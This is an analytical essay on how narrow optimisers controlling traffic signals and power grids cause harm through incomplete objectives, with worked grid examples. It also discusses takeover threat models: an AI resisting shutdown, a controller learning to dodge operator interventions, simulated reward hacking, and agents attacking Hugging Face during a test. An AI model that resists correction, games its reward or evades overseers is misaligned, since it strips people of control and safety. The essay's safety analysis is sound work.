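# Narrow AI in control of traffic, power and other critical systems: how incomplete instructions cause harm and how to specify against it

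## What the danger is, and how it differs from a takeover by superintelligent machines

One scenario that Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) take seriously in *Rise of Concerns About AI* is an autonomous computer system with access to dangerous resources, such as large weapons, devices that synthesise biologically active molecules, or a major portion of the world's financial markets. They write that such a system could be especially dangerous without careful human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

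The same is true of more ordinary programs, such as those that time traffic signals and balance power grids. Some of them search for the settings that score best on a measure their designers chose. If the measure leaves out something people care about, the program will ignore it or use it up to get a better score. When the program controls a critical system, meaning one that lives or essential services depend on, people can get hurt. This can happen without malice, understanding or even machine learning. Many of the documented accidents involved conventional programs that engineers wrote by hand.

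In public debate, people tend to confuse this danger with a world takeover by machines far more intelligent than humans. The two dangers share an underlying cause but require different conditions.

### The terms, at one junction

A city might replace the fixed signal timings at a crossroads with a program that chooses, second by second, which direction gets a green light. The crossroads joins a busy main road and a side street, and has signals for cars and a push-button for pedestrians. The program is an optimiser, which means it searches for the actions that score best on a stated measure, called its objective. Here the objective is the average time vehicles spend waiting, as recorded by wire loops under the road, and lower is better. A constraint is a condition that the chosen actions must satisfy even if breaking it would improve the score. One constraint here is that the program must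 never show green to two crossing streams of traffic.

The specification is everything the designers tell the system about its task: the objective, the constraints, the actions it may take, and the fallback for failures such as a broken road sensor. The system's authority is the range, speed and reach of the actions it may take without anyone's approval. Two controllers could run the same code but differ greatly in authority, if one may only lengthen a green light by five seconds at one junction and the other sets every signal in the city.

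The controller is a narrow system, competent at one task and with no understanding of anything outside it. It may cut queues better than any traffic engineer, but it only processes numbers from the loops and has no concept of a queue, a car or a person. Its designers can write its rules by hand or use reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a reward (this method's term for the objective). The controller tries out timings over thousands of simulated mornings and keeps whatever behaviour raises the reward. The result is a policy, often a neural network, that picks an action based on what the controller observes.

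The loops do not detect people on foot, so the objective leaves out their waiting time. A green light for pedestrians makes cars wait, which only worsens the score. Without a constraint about pedestrians, the best-scoring plan never lets them cross. They press the button, wait, lose patience and walk out between the cars. The average wait of vehicles was a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stood in for the true objective of getting everybody across quickly and safely. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) gives the general rule that an optimiser will often push whatever its objective leaves out to extreme values.

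Researchers have produced much the same behaviour in simulation. In one test setting in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reinforcement learning controls some of the vehicles merging on to a highway from an on-ramp, and a model of human drivers controls the others. The true objective was a short mean commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. The trained vehicle stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Traffic on the highway ran fast, which raised the average, while the commutes of the cars stuck behind the stopped vehicle grew without end. The researchers deliberately chose a flawed reward to study its effects, so the result does not show how often real designers make this mistake. It does show that a flawed reward can look harmless, since few people would object to average speed as a measure of traffic flow.

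### What each danger needs

The junction can hurt people only if four conditions hold. The controller must set the lights itself; if it only proposed timings to an engineer, the endless red would be just a proposal. The specification must be incomplete in a way that matters. The controller must act faster than people can follow, and there must be nobody in a position to step in before the harm is done.

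Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may intervene too late when a machine goes wrong. Machines no more intelligent than humans may still outperform them at a task by being quicker and more precise, so people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. Whether a machine is too fast depends on how quickly people can correct it. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is not fast, and the owner could presumably have shut it down during those months, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot sense their position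 and so cannot stand.

The junction has the same problem. The city may well be able to switch back to the old timings, but its only sensors count vehicles, and by that measure the new controller is a success. People who leave something out of the objective can easily leave it out of the monitoring too, because they chose both with the same things in mind. Even with better information, a person may intervene too late. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents linked to misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots.

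A takeover requires much more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties drawn from existing threat models: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in circumstances unlike those of training), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Our signal controller can show reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy objective while doing badly on the true one). A trained controller can also misgeneralise, and it has some autonomy, which is one part of agency. It does not deceive anyone, copy itself or protect itself. The properties it shares with the threat models mostly concern how an objective goes wrong, and those it lacks are mostly the ones that would let a system act against the people in charge of it.

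Uuk and colleagues adopt a related distinction from an earlier international report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until oversight becomes impractical. In active loss of control, the system evades or opposes oversight. They study only the active kind because, they argue, it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that merely behaves unpredictably.

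Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. The system pursues whatever objective people gave it. It can work out that it will fail at that objective if someone switches it off, so it takes steps beforehand to prevent this. The argument depends on the system having some model of the switch, the people near it, and ways to influence them. The signal controller has no such model. It receives loop counts and sets coloured lights, and when an engineer restores the old timings, it does not undo the change.

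The distinction between the two dangers is not entirely sharp. If designers train a controller in a simulator where operators sometimes take control, and the controller loses reward each time they do, it may learn whatever timings make operators intervene less often, including timings that merely avoid setting off their alarms. It could learn this without any concept of an operator. This is still far from planning against people, and an engineer can find and remove the cause in the training set-up, but it is a reason to check that operators can correct the controller rather than assume it.

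| | Harm by a narrow system | Takeover by a superintelligent one |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | One task, often done faster than people can follow | General, and beyond people's own |
| What goes wrong first | The specification leaves something out | The objective leaves something out |
| Part that people play | They grant authority and notice too late | They are obstacles that the system plans around |
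| Response to correction | It stops or changes | It evades or resists |
| Reach of the harm | Whatever people have wired the system to | Whatever the system can get hold of |

### Clueless machines

Several writers have argued that narrow AI is the real danger and that talk of a takeover distracts from it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) called the takeover story an urban legend. He thought a more pressing problem was that people are handing control of their affairs to artificial agents that cannot think, which he described as "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He considered the process insidious because each step makes sense on its own. Nobody does long sums on paper with a calculator at hand, and a doctor who defied a diagnostic system more reliable than any doctor would risk a malpractice suit. But people credit such tools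 with more understanding than they have, and they lose the skills they would need if the tools failed.

Most of Dennett's examples are tools that give advice, such as a calculator or a navigation device, and they do harm when a person trusts them too far. His account therefore best explains how a city comes to hand over its traffic signals, starting with a trial at one junction at night, then extending it to the rush hour and then to the district, with shorter queues to justify each extension. It explains less well what happens once the controller runs the signals, because the controller is then doing exactly what it is good at rather than working beyond its competence.

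The same gap appears in an argument by the AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017), who wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that the focus on superhuman intelligence was hiding a real threat from "subhuman intelligence". He argued that AI systems have very high expertise, but only in very narrow areas. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on the board. People see the expertise, assume the system is competent in other areas too, and use it where it does not work. A medical program then recommends the wrong treatment for a disease outside its knowledge, or a self-driving car crashes in a situation nobody anticipated. Bundy wanted systems to carry a model of their own limits and warn the user when they exceed them. That is a good remedy for those cases, but it would not help the pedestrians, because the controller that keeps them waiting stays within its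 limits and so would give no warning.

Bundy thought that dumb machines threaten individual people, not humanity, unless someone lets them release weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan and Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would have detected a Soviet missile launch and lasers would have destroyed the missiles within seconds, too quickly for any human decision. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that set off the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, but each time a person had to decide whether to respond.

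The exception somewhat weakens the rule. A program that mistakes the moon for missiles is about as intelligent as one that misreads a crossing, but it is connected to more dangerous machinery. Power grids, water supplies and city-wide traffic control fall between a single car and a nuclear arsenal. The same reply applies to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that developers of narrow systems already struggle with badly specified tasks, but holds that the outcomes stay limited to particular domains. That is mostly true, but a single domain can be as large as a country's electricity supply.

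Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI* that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that touches the physical world, and he came close to saying that the program doesn't matter. He imagined cheap, printable assassination drones and asked whether it makes any difference if teenagers, terrorists, an AI or a random process sends them out. He is right about where harm becomes possible, which is why how much authority to give a program should be decided separately. But his argument goes too far for infrastructure. A society can try to get rid of killer drones, but a city will keep its traffic lights, and it matters what controls them. Random timings would be a nuisance to everyone but would sometimes let pedestrians cross, while an optimiser with incomplete instructions can find a pattern that never does and keep using it.

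### The objection from testing

A more practical objection is that such a system would never get its authority. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical work, so a system that takes its instructions too literally would fail early.

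This is persuasive for glaring faults, and much sound engineering works this way. It is weaker for a fault that the trial does not measure. If the city judges its new controller by vehicle waiting times, the controller will easily pass its trial even if it has a fault that waiting times don't reveal. The essay's own example of a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis in hospital patients also supports this point. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a physician who has yet to notice anything. The essay uses this example to explain why adoption is slow where safety is at stake, but the tool had reached hospitals despite this flaw.

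### Russell's reply, and whether distance matters

The computer scientist Cal Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in 2026, the day after several employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the systems they were building might kill billions of people. He answers that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He is still alarmed by an incident in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport argues that OpenAI took a common technology, gave it dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment.

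That diagnosis is about authority, and it would hold whether or not superintelligence is possible. It also doesn't fit a neat division of the subject, since the agents were built on general-purpose language models and were nothing like a traffic signal. Newport gives little argument for his claim about what the laboratories cannot build, but his claim about harm does not depend on it.

Russell argues that the sceptics misplace the fault, which lies in what he calls the standard model of AI. In this model, a machine pursues a fixed objective that people specify, but people cannot specify it completely and correctly. Greater capability then makes matters worse, because the machine gets better at achieving the wrong thing on a larger scale. To the argument that intelligence has many dimensions, which Bundy also relied on, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories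 than humans, but that this has done little to help them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answers that the program might understand this perfectly well, but the problems would not affect its choices because they concern things that people left out of the objective.

The junction example supports his point on a small scale. Suppose the city adds cameras and a flawless pedestrian detector but doesn't change the controller's objective. The controller now has far better information about people on foot, but its objective still gives it no reason to stop any car for them. It might even learn that pedestrians give up and go elsewhere after a long enough red, which clears the crossing.

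Experiments on narrow systems also provide some support. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents of varying model capacity on flawed rewards in Atari games and in simulators of traffic, COVID and glucose control, then scored them on the true objective. In some of these settings, but not all, the true score fell as capacity grew, sometimes suddenly past a threshold. These were simulations, and the researchers introduced the flaws deliberately. Still, the results mean that a modest controller can pass its trials and a more capable successor can fail with the same objective, which is a problem for anyone relying on earlier test results.

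The experiments do not cover the other half of Russell's case, the machine that defends itself against being switched off. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies on their eight properties and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study was sound enough to support a stronger judgement that a property is present, and the systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

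Dietterich and Horvitz were willing to assume that the risk of machines escaping control was very small and far in the future. Bundy did not expect general intelligence soon, and Dennett thought that the handover of control to unthinking machines would reach its tipping point much sooner than any takeover. General AI agents have improved since then. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), by February 2026 they could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models go well beyond that.

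This progress doesn't weaken the warnings about narrow systems, because they never depended on superintelligence being remote. The four conditions at the junction don't involve general intelligence or depend on when it arrives, and Wiener could already describe the bottle factory in 1960. Readers have the same reasons to worry about the pedestrians whether they expect superintelligent machines within five years or think them impossible. Dennett, Bundy and Newport's only mistake is to treat the two dangers as competing, so that taking one seriously means playing down the other.

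Dietterich and Horvitz named one class of risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. Their example was a self-driving car that sets off at 125 miles an hour when someone orders it to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They remarked that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. Their remedy was a system that reasons about what people intend and asks when it is unsure. A signal controller cannot do that, so every requirement it has to meet must be in the specification or enforced by some limit around the controller. A general system might well work out what people meant, but by Russell's argument that alone would give it no reason to comply.

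Both dangers therefore come from an objective that omits something people value, but a superintelligent machine might resist correction, while the signal controller does not work against the engineer who comes to change its timings. This makes the danger from narrow AI more tractable. It is still serious, because the person who walked out between the cars may already be dead by the time somebody notices the problem, even if the system can be back under control within a minute.

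## Why an optimiser pushes what its instructions omit to extremes

The pedestrians at the junction never got a green light because it would have delayed the cars, and the objective counted only cars. Russell stated his general rule about omissions in a comment that the website Edge published with Lanier's essay. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for instead of what he wanted.

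An optimiser gains nothing directly from the variables its objective omits, so it isn't obvious why it would push them to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises this doubt. It says Russell's claim is likely to hold when a system maximises or minimises something and so drives it to values that would not occur naturally, but is less clear when the variables only need to take plausible values. Much depends on how the omitted variables are connected to the ones in the objective. This connection is easiest to see in linear programming, one of the simplest kinds of optimisation with constraints.

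### Why the answer lies at a corner

In a linear programme, the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables, with no squares or products. If there are only two variables, an engineer can draw the problem on paper. Each constraint is a straight line with a permitted side, and together the constraints usually enclose a polygon of permitted choices. The cost is like a flat, tilted board lying over the polygon. There is a downhill direction from every point inside, so a search for the lowest cost continues until it meets an edge. The cost usually still falls in one direction along the edge, so the search follows the edge to a corner, where another edge stops it.

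The same is true with thousands of variables. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from a course at MIT, states the theorem that if the permitted region contains no straight line extending for ever in both directions, then for any linear cost, either the cost can fall without limit or some corner is optimal. *LP Formulation and Geometry* defines a corner in a problem with n variables as a permitted point where n independent constraints bind, meaning that they hold with no slack. The objective therefore picks out a corner, and the constraints determine where it is.

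This explains what happens when a designer leaves out a constraint. At a corner with exactly n binding constraints, deleting one frees a single direction of movement. If the score improves in that direction, the answer moves until it meets another constraint, which may be far away. If there is no other constraint in the way, it moves without limit. *MATH484 Linear Programming* gives an example with no best answer, because for any score one names, some permitted point achieves it.

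The case with no best answer is less dangerous, because the solver reports an error and somebody looks into it. When the answer instead moves to the next limit, the solver returns an ordinary-looking plan with a better score than before.

The objective may also be constant in the direction that the missing constraint leaves free. Another problem in the same notes has a stretch of edge along which every point is equally good. A solver will return one of these points, but its choice won't reflect anything people care about beyond the objective. Russell's "often" is needed partly because an omitted variable that doesn't affect the objective may end up anywhere, extreme or not.

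### Three generators and three lines

On every power grid, a person or program must decide how much each generator should produce. Engineers call this economic dispatch when the aim is to meet demand at the lowest cost. The basic version of the problem leaves out the network, according to lecture slides from the University at Buffalo. *Optimal Power Flow* explains that this matters because electricity divides among the lines following physical laws, and the cheapest plan may push more through a line than it can carry.

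A small grid with invented figures shows the effect. It has three buses, which are points where lines, generators and customers connect. Three identical lines join them in a triangle, each able to carry up to 150 MW. All the customers are at bus 3 and need 300 MW. The generator at bus 1 costs $20 per megawatt-hour, the one at bus 2 costs $50, and the one at bus 3 costs $90. Each can produce up to 300 MW.

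Power from bus 1 can reach bus 3 directly over one line, or through bus 2 over two. The lines are identical, so the longer path has twice the electrical opposition and carries half as much power. Two thirds of the transfer therefore takes the direct line and one third the longer path. The same is true of power sent from bus 2 to bus 3. If P1 and P2 are the outputs at buses 1 and 2 in megawatts, the flows are:

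- line 1-3: ⅔ P1 + ⅓ P2
- line 2-3: ⅓ P1 + ⅔ P2
- line 1-2: ⅓ P1 − ⅓ P2

Power generated at bus 3 is already where the customers are, so it uses no line. These formulas rely on a common simplification, which *Optimal Power Flow* breaks into three assumptions: voltages are at their nominal level, line resistance is negligible, and voltage angles differ little between buses. Texas A&M's *Lecture 22* (2023) uses a similar triangle, in which a 180 MW load puts 120 MW on the direct line and overloads it by 20 percent.

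If the specification says only that supply must equal demand and omits line limits, the cheapest plan is to run bus 1 at 300 MW and the others at zero, for $6,000 an hour. Line 1-3 then carries 200 MW, a third more than its rating, and the other two lines carry 100 MW each. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it may fail or its protective equipment may disconnect it. If line 1-3 trips, lines 1-2 and 2-3 must each carry all 300 MW, twice their rating. They trip as well, and the customers lose their supply.

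**Limits on the intact network.** Suppose the designers now add each line's rating. Bus 1 can send at most 225 MW on its own, since two thirds of its power flows on line 1-3, which is limited to 150 MW. Bus 3 would have to supply the other 75 MW, and the total cost would be $11,250 an hour. A cheaper plan replaces some of bus 1's power with power from bus 2, which takes up half as much of line 1-3 per megawatt. Reducing bus 1 by 75 MW makes room for 150 MW from bus 2, so the expensive generator at bus 3 can stop. Buses 1 and 2 then supply 150 MW each, for $3,000 plus $7,500, or $10,500 an hour. Line 1-3 carries 100 MW from bus 1 and 50 MW from bus 2, which is exactly its limit. Line 2-3 is also exactly full, and the flows on line 1-2 cancel out.

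Every line is now within its rating, but a single fault can still cause a blackout. If line 1-3 trips, all 300 MW has to enter bus 3 over line 2-3, which can carry only half of that. The specification did not require spare capacity for emergencies, so the optimiser left none on the two lines that lead to the customers.

Grid engineers deal with this through a rule called N-1 security, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component. Losing either line into bus 3 leaves one route, rated at 150 MW, so buses 1 and 2 together may send no more than 150 MW. Bus 1 is the cheaper of the two and supplies all of it, and bus 3 generates the rest. The cost is $3,000 plus $13,500, or $16,500 an hour. In normal operation, line 1-3 carries 100 MW and the other two lines carry 50 MW each. If line 1-3 trips, the other two carry 150 MW each, which is the most they can carry.

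The rule covers generators as well as lines. If the generator at bus 3 fails, the one at bus 2 can make up the missing 150 MW if it can start quickly enough. The flows are then the same as in the previous plan, and the intact lines can carry them. If the generator at bus 1 fails, the one at bus 3 can meet all the demand alone.

| What the specification includes | Output at buses 1, 2 and 3 (MW) | Cost per hour | Line 1-3, normally (MW) | Line 2-3, if line 1-3 trips (MW) |
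|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand only | 300, 0, 0 | $6,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Demand and line ratings | 150, 150, 0 | $10,500 | 150 | 300 |
| Demand, line ratings and N-1 security | 150, 0, 150 | $16,500 | 100 | 150 |

Reading the table upwards shows the effect of deleting constraints. Removing N-1 security moves the answer from the secure plan to the point where two lines are full, and saves $6,000 an hour. Removing the line ratings as well moves it to the point where the cheapest generator meets all the demand, and saves another $4,500. Anyone watching only the cost would think the program had improved each time.

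Without the requirement to meet demand, the cheapest plan is to generate nothing. If the designers keep that requirement but forget the line limits, the maximum output of each generator and the rule that output cannot be negative, the program can, on paper, keep moving generation from bus 3 to bus 1 forever. Each megawatt moved saves another $70, so no plan is the cheapest.

If each line could carry one megawatt more, the cheapest secure plan would use one more megawatt from bus 1 and one less from bus 3, and would cost $70 an hour less. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the constraint. A high shadow price shows that an optimiser can gain a lot if the constraint is removed or set too loosely, but it can only help with constraints that somebody has thought of.

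A real grid operator is unlikely to forget N-1 security. Optimal power flow, the version of the problem that includes the network, dates to the 1960s, and a security-constrained form adds the analysis of possible failures (Texas A&M, 2025). But other omissions are ordinary. The same slides list bus voltages among the limits that the optimisation should respect, with a note that the simulation software does not yet implement them. Anyone using that software to plan a dispatch would need to check the voltages separately.

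### A model of incomplete objectives

The dispatch example is linear, so its solution jumps between corners of the feasible region. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies the same problem without assuming linearity. It draws on the economics of contracts, which routinely fail to cover every situation because people make mistakes, enforcement is difficult, or working out and drafting the terms is expensive. Objectives for AI systems are similarly incomplete because designers make mistakes, some things are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already drawn this parallel.

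The parallel has a limit. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an artificial agent has no inherent values and so no inherent conflict with the person it works for. A contractor may cut corners to make money, but a dispatch program has only the objective that people wrote for it, which differs from what they want because they could not write all of that down.

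In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world consists of L attributes. A person's utility, a number for how good they find the state, rises with every attribute. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the machine a proxy objective that names only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the limits of the resources, until the proxy is as high as possible.

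Their example is a system that recommends content to users and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and a shared resource budget limits the sum of their squares to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the proxy includes only those two.

In a simple example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so the squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. The machine raises the two named attributes by taking resources from the others. When all four reach 5, utility peaks at 20. The machine continues because the proxy can still rise, and it stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout,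 from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. As with the pedestrians, if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and get a higher score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this isn't surprising, and that the result need not be bad, because people may care so little about the omitted attribute that the gain elsewhere outweighs the loss.

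Their main theorem gives the conditions under which fully optimising an incomplete proxy must end badly. Loosely, the condition is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In exact terms, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. If so, a machine that fully optimises any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually bring utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers chose to name and whichever algorithm the machine uses. The condition is also necessary, because without it a machine could fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

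Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility a person gains from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to provide it. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 at level 1 and about 0.07 at level 7. The theorem applies if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows and some further technical conditions hold. The machine then keeps moving resources from things that are running out to things people already have plenty of.

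The theorem makes strong assumptions: every attribute competes with every other, the machine never stops short of the maximum, and nobody changes the objective on the way. The unlimited loss also depends on the machine always being able to free more resources by cutting an omitted attribute further. Real systems usually limit how far such cuts can go. In the three-bus grid, for example, customers can lose at most their full supply of 300 MW. The model is therefore better evidence of the direction in which an incomplete objective pushes a system than of how much harm will result.

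### When an omission does no harm

Designers leave almost everything out of every objective, usually without harm. One reason is that most of what they omit doesn't compete with what they include. For example, line 1-2 has a limit of 150 MW. With all the customers at bus 3, it never carries more than 100 MW in normal operation, whatever the generators do, so deleting the limit from the intact-network problem changes nothing, though deleting the same limit on line 1-3 would be dangerous.

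An omitted quantity may even improve along with the objective. If the cheap generator at bus 1 is a hydroelectric dam and the others burn gas, a program that minimises cost will also keep emissions low without being told to. If the generator at bus 1 burns coal, the same program will raise emissions as long as coal stays cheap.

A harmless omission can become harmful without any change to the program. If the customers moved from bus 3 to bus 2, bus 1 would again be the cheapest source for all 300 MW. Two thirds of that power, 200 MW, would flow over line 1-2, and the line's missing limit would matter a great deal. Engineers who have judged an omission safe may therefore need to review it again whenever demand, prices or equipment change.

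Weak optimisation also protects people. In the recommendation example, utility rises throughout the first half of the process, so a machine that stopped there would have done only good. Suppose the grid program may depart from the secure plan by at most 10 MW. It moves 10 MW from bus 3 to bus 1 and saves $700 an hour. If line 1-3 then trips, the other lines carry 160 MW, about 7 percent too much, which may well give operators time to react. Without the limit, the overload would be 100 percent. This protection is unreliable, though, because engineers are always trying to make optimisers stronger. Its loss may also explain why some of the simulated agents mentioned earlier did worse on the true objective as their capacity grew.

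Giving the system a target instead of something to maximise can also help. A controller that only has to keep a reservoir between two levels cannot do any better once the water is there, so it can leave everything else alone. But a controller told to hold the level as steady as possible is minimising variation, and it can always run the pumps a little harder to remove another millimetre of it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes the same point in its title.

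### Two remedies that work in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can prevent the loss. One is to stop the machine from altering anything its objective leaves out. If the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, and the proxy matches what people want from the named ones, any increase in the proxy also makes people better off.

In the recommendation example, holding the omitted attributes fixed is safe but useless. Diversity and well-being, fixed at 7 each, take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget, so the machine cannot improve on the starting values of the other two attributes. It could do some good only if there were resources to spare. A larger difficulty is that designers would have to protect a large and unknown set of attributes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge.

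The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals a person looks at the state of the world and then switches the machine off, lets it continue or gives it a new proxy. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two checks the machine might destroy a great deal of something omitted for a tiny gain in something named. The only sure protection against that is to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and gives up an omitted attribute only to gain on a named one.

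With this assumption, the person should name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. For small enough changes, a higher proxy score then means higher utility. In the example these are revenue and engagement, so the original proxy is a good choice until all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. Someone who checks at that moment will switch the machine off with utility at 20.

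Combining the two remedies is guaranteed to reach the best possible state if utility and the resource limits have suitably regular shapes. At each check, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine must leave the rest unchanged. In this example, it might first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then trade well-being for engagement in the same way. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes replacing the fixed objective altogether with a new model of AI in which the machine is uncertain about its true objective.

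The proof assumes that the person doing the checking sees the whole state of the world, including whatever the objective omits, and knows how much they care about each part of it. A city that has only vehicle sensors at its junction lacks this information, and could revise the controller's objective every week without ever discovering the pedestrians. The proof also assumes that the machine does not interfere with the revisions. A signal controller is unlikely to interfere, but a more capable system might.

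The proof also works only if the machine changes the world so little between checks that the current proxy is still a good guide by the next one. The maximum change is the machine's speed multiplied by the time between checks. A controller that works ten times as fast therefore needs checks ten times as often, or a limit that slows it down again.

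## Deciding how much control to hand over

It makes sense to decide how much authority a program will have before anyone writes its objective. A designer can slow the program down, limit the size of its actions, or keep a person between it and the machinery. Designers never know everything their specification leaves out, but they can decide how far the program can act on an omission. In the three-bus example, the grid program's specification was still incomplete, but limiting how far the program could depart from the secure plan kept the overload after a failure small.

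What a program controls matters much more for this decision than how intelligent it is. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example of robotic welding equipment, which has a simple control system but several layers of protection because it can badly injure people.

### Four grades of authority

For most systems, four grades are enough to describe the options.

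| Grade | What the program may do at the junction | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest new signal timings | Judge the suggestion and enter the timings |
| Action after approval | Load new timings once somebody accepts them | Accept or reject each change |
| Automatic action within bounds | Change timings by itself, up to fixed limits | Set the limits, watch, and step in if needed |
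| Full control | Set any timings that the signals can show | Watch, and switch it off if needed |

Advice and approval have different effects when the engineer is busy or bored, even though they look similar. The old timings stay in place if the engineer stops reading advice, but clicking "accept" without reading puts the program's timings into effect with no human check.

Approval also breaks down when there are too many decisions. Suppose a program proposes new timings for 50 junctions in every 90-second signal cycle, or one proposal every 1.8 seconds. Nobody can judge them at that rate, so the person approving them will either accept them all or hold up the traffic. If they accept them all, the system is automatic in practice, but it may lack the limits its designers would have set for an automatic system.

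A limit on each action doesn't necessarily limit the total. If a program may lengthen a green light by at most five seconds each cycle, and each change counts from the previous one, the light can be a minute longer after twelve cycles, which take 18 minutes. The designers can prevent this by measuring the five seconds from the engineers' original plan.

One program can also have more control over some actions than others. A city might let its controller adjust green lights for cars automatically but require an engineer's approval before it shortens the time for people to cross.

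### How much authority optimisers have now

On power grids, optimisers routinely act automatically. In the organised US electricity markets, software solves a much larger version of the three-bus dispatch problem about every five minutes and sends the results to generators. A faster system, automatic generation control, adjusts some generators every few seconds to balance supply and demand. Control room operators can override these programs, but they do not approve each instruction.

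Most of this software uses conventional optimisation and control, with equations that engineers wrote. Grid operators use machine learning more for forecasts, such as those of demand or wind power, than for control. A forecast is more than advice if a dispatch program acts on it without anyone checking it, because it then helps control the generators.

Many cities also routinely give adaptive traffic signals limited control. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, reads detectors in the road and repeatedly lengthens or shortens green lights by a few seconds, within limits that engineers set. It relies on a traffic model and hand-written rules, not a learned policy. Google's Green Light only recommends new timings, based on driving data, and the city's engineers decide whether to adopt them.

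Engineers have tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning mostly in simulators, with some trials on real streets. If engineers stand by during a street trial and correct the program whenever it does something odd, a good result is evidence of how the program performs with their help, which it usually won't have in routine use.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but its announcement gives no method, data or probability.

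### Choosing the grade

The right grade of control depends on how large and fast the program's actions can be, whether people can undo them, how far their effects spread, and whether anyone could notice and respond in time. Williams and Yampolskiy offer a framework for working through these questions before an accident happens.

They begin with what the program controls, which they call its target, and recommend repeating the analysis for several targets. In a chemical plant, for example, the same output can be described as an electrical signal, the movement of a valve, a flow of liquid or a change in a reaction further on. At the junction, the program controls the lamps and, through them, the queue, the traffic reaching the next junction and the route of an ambulance. A designer who considers only the lamps may conclude that the worst possible outcome is a long red light, and overlook the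 harm from delaying the ambulance.

For each target, the designer estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken over the program and is trying to do as much harm as possible. Real accidents will almost always do less, but this method doesn't require anyone to guess which requirement the specification has left out.

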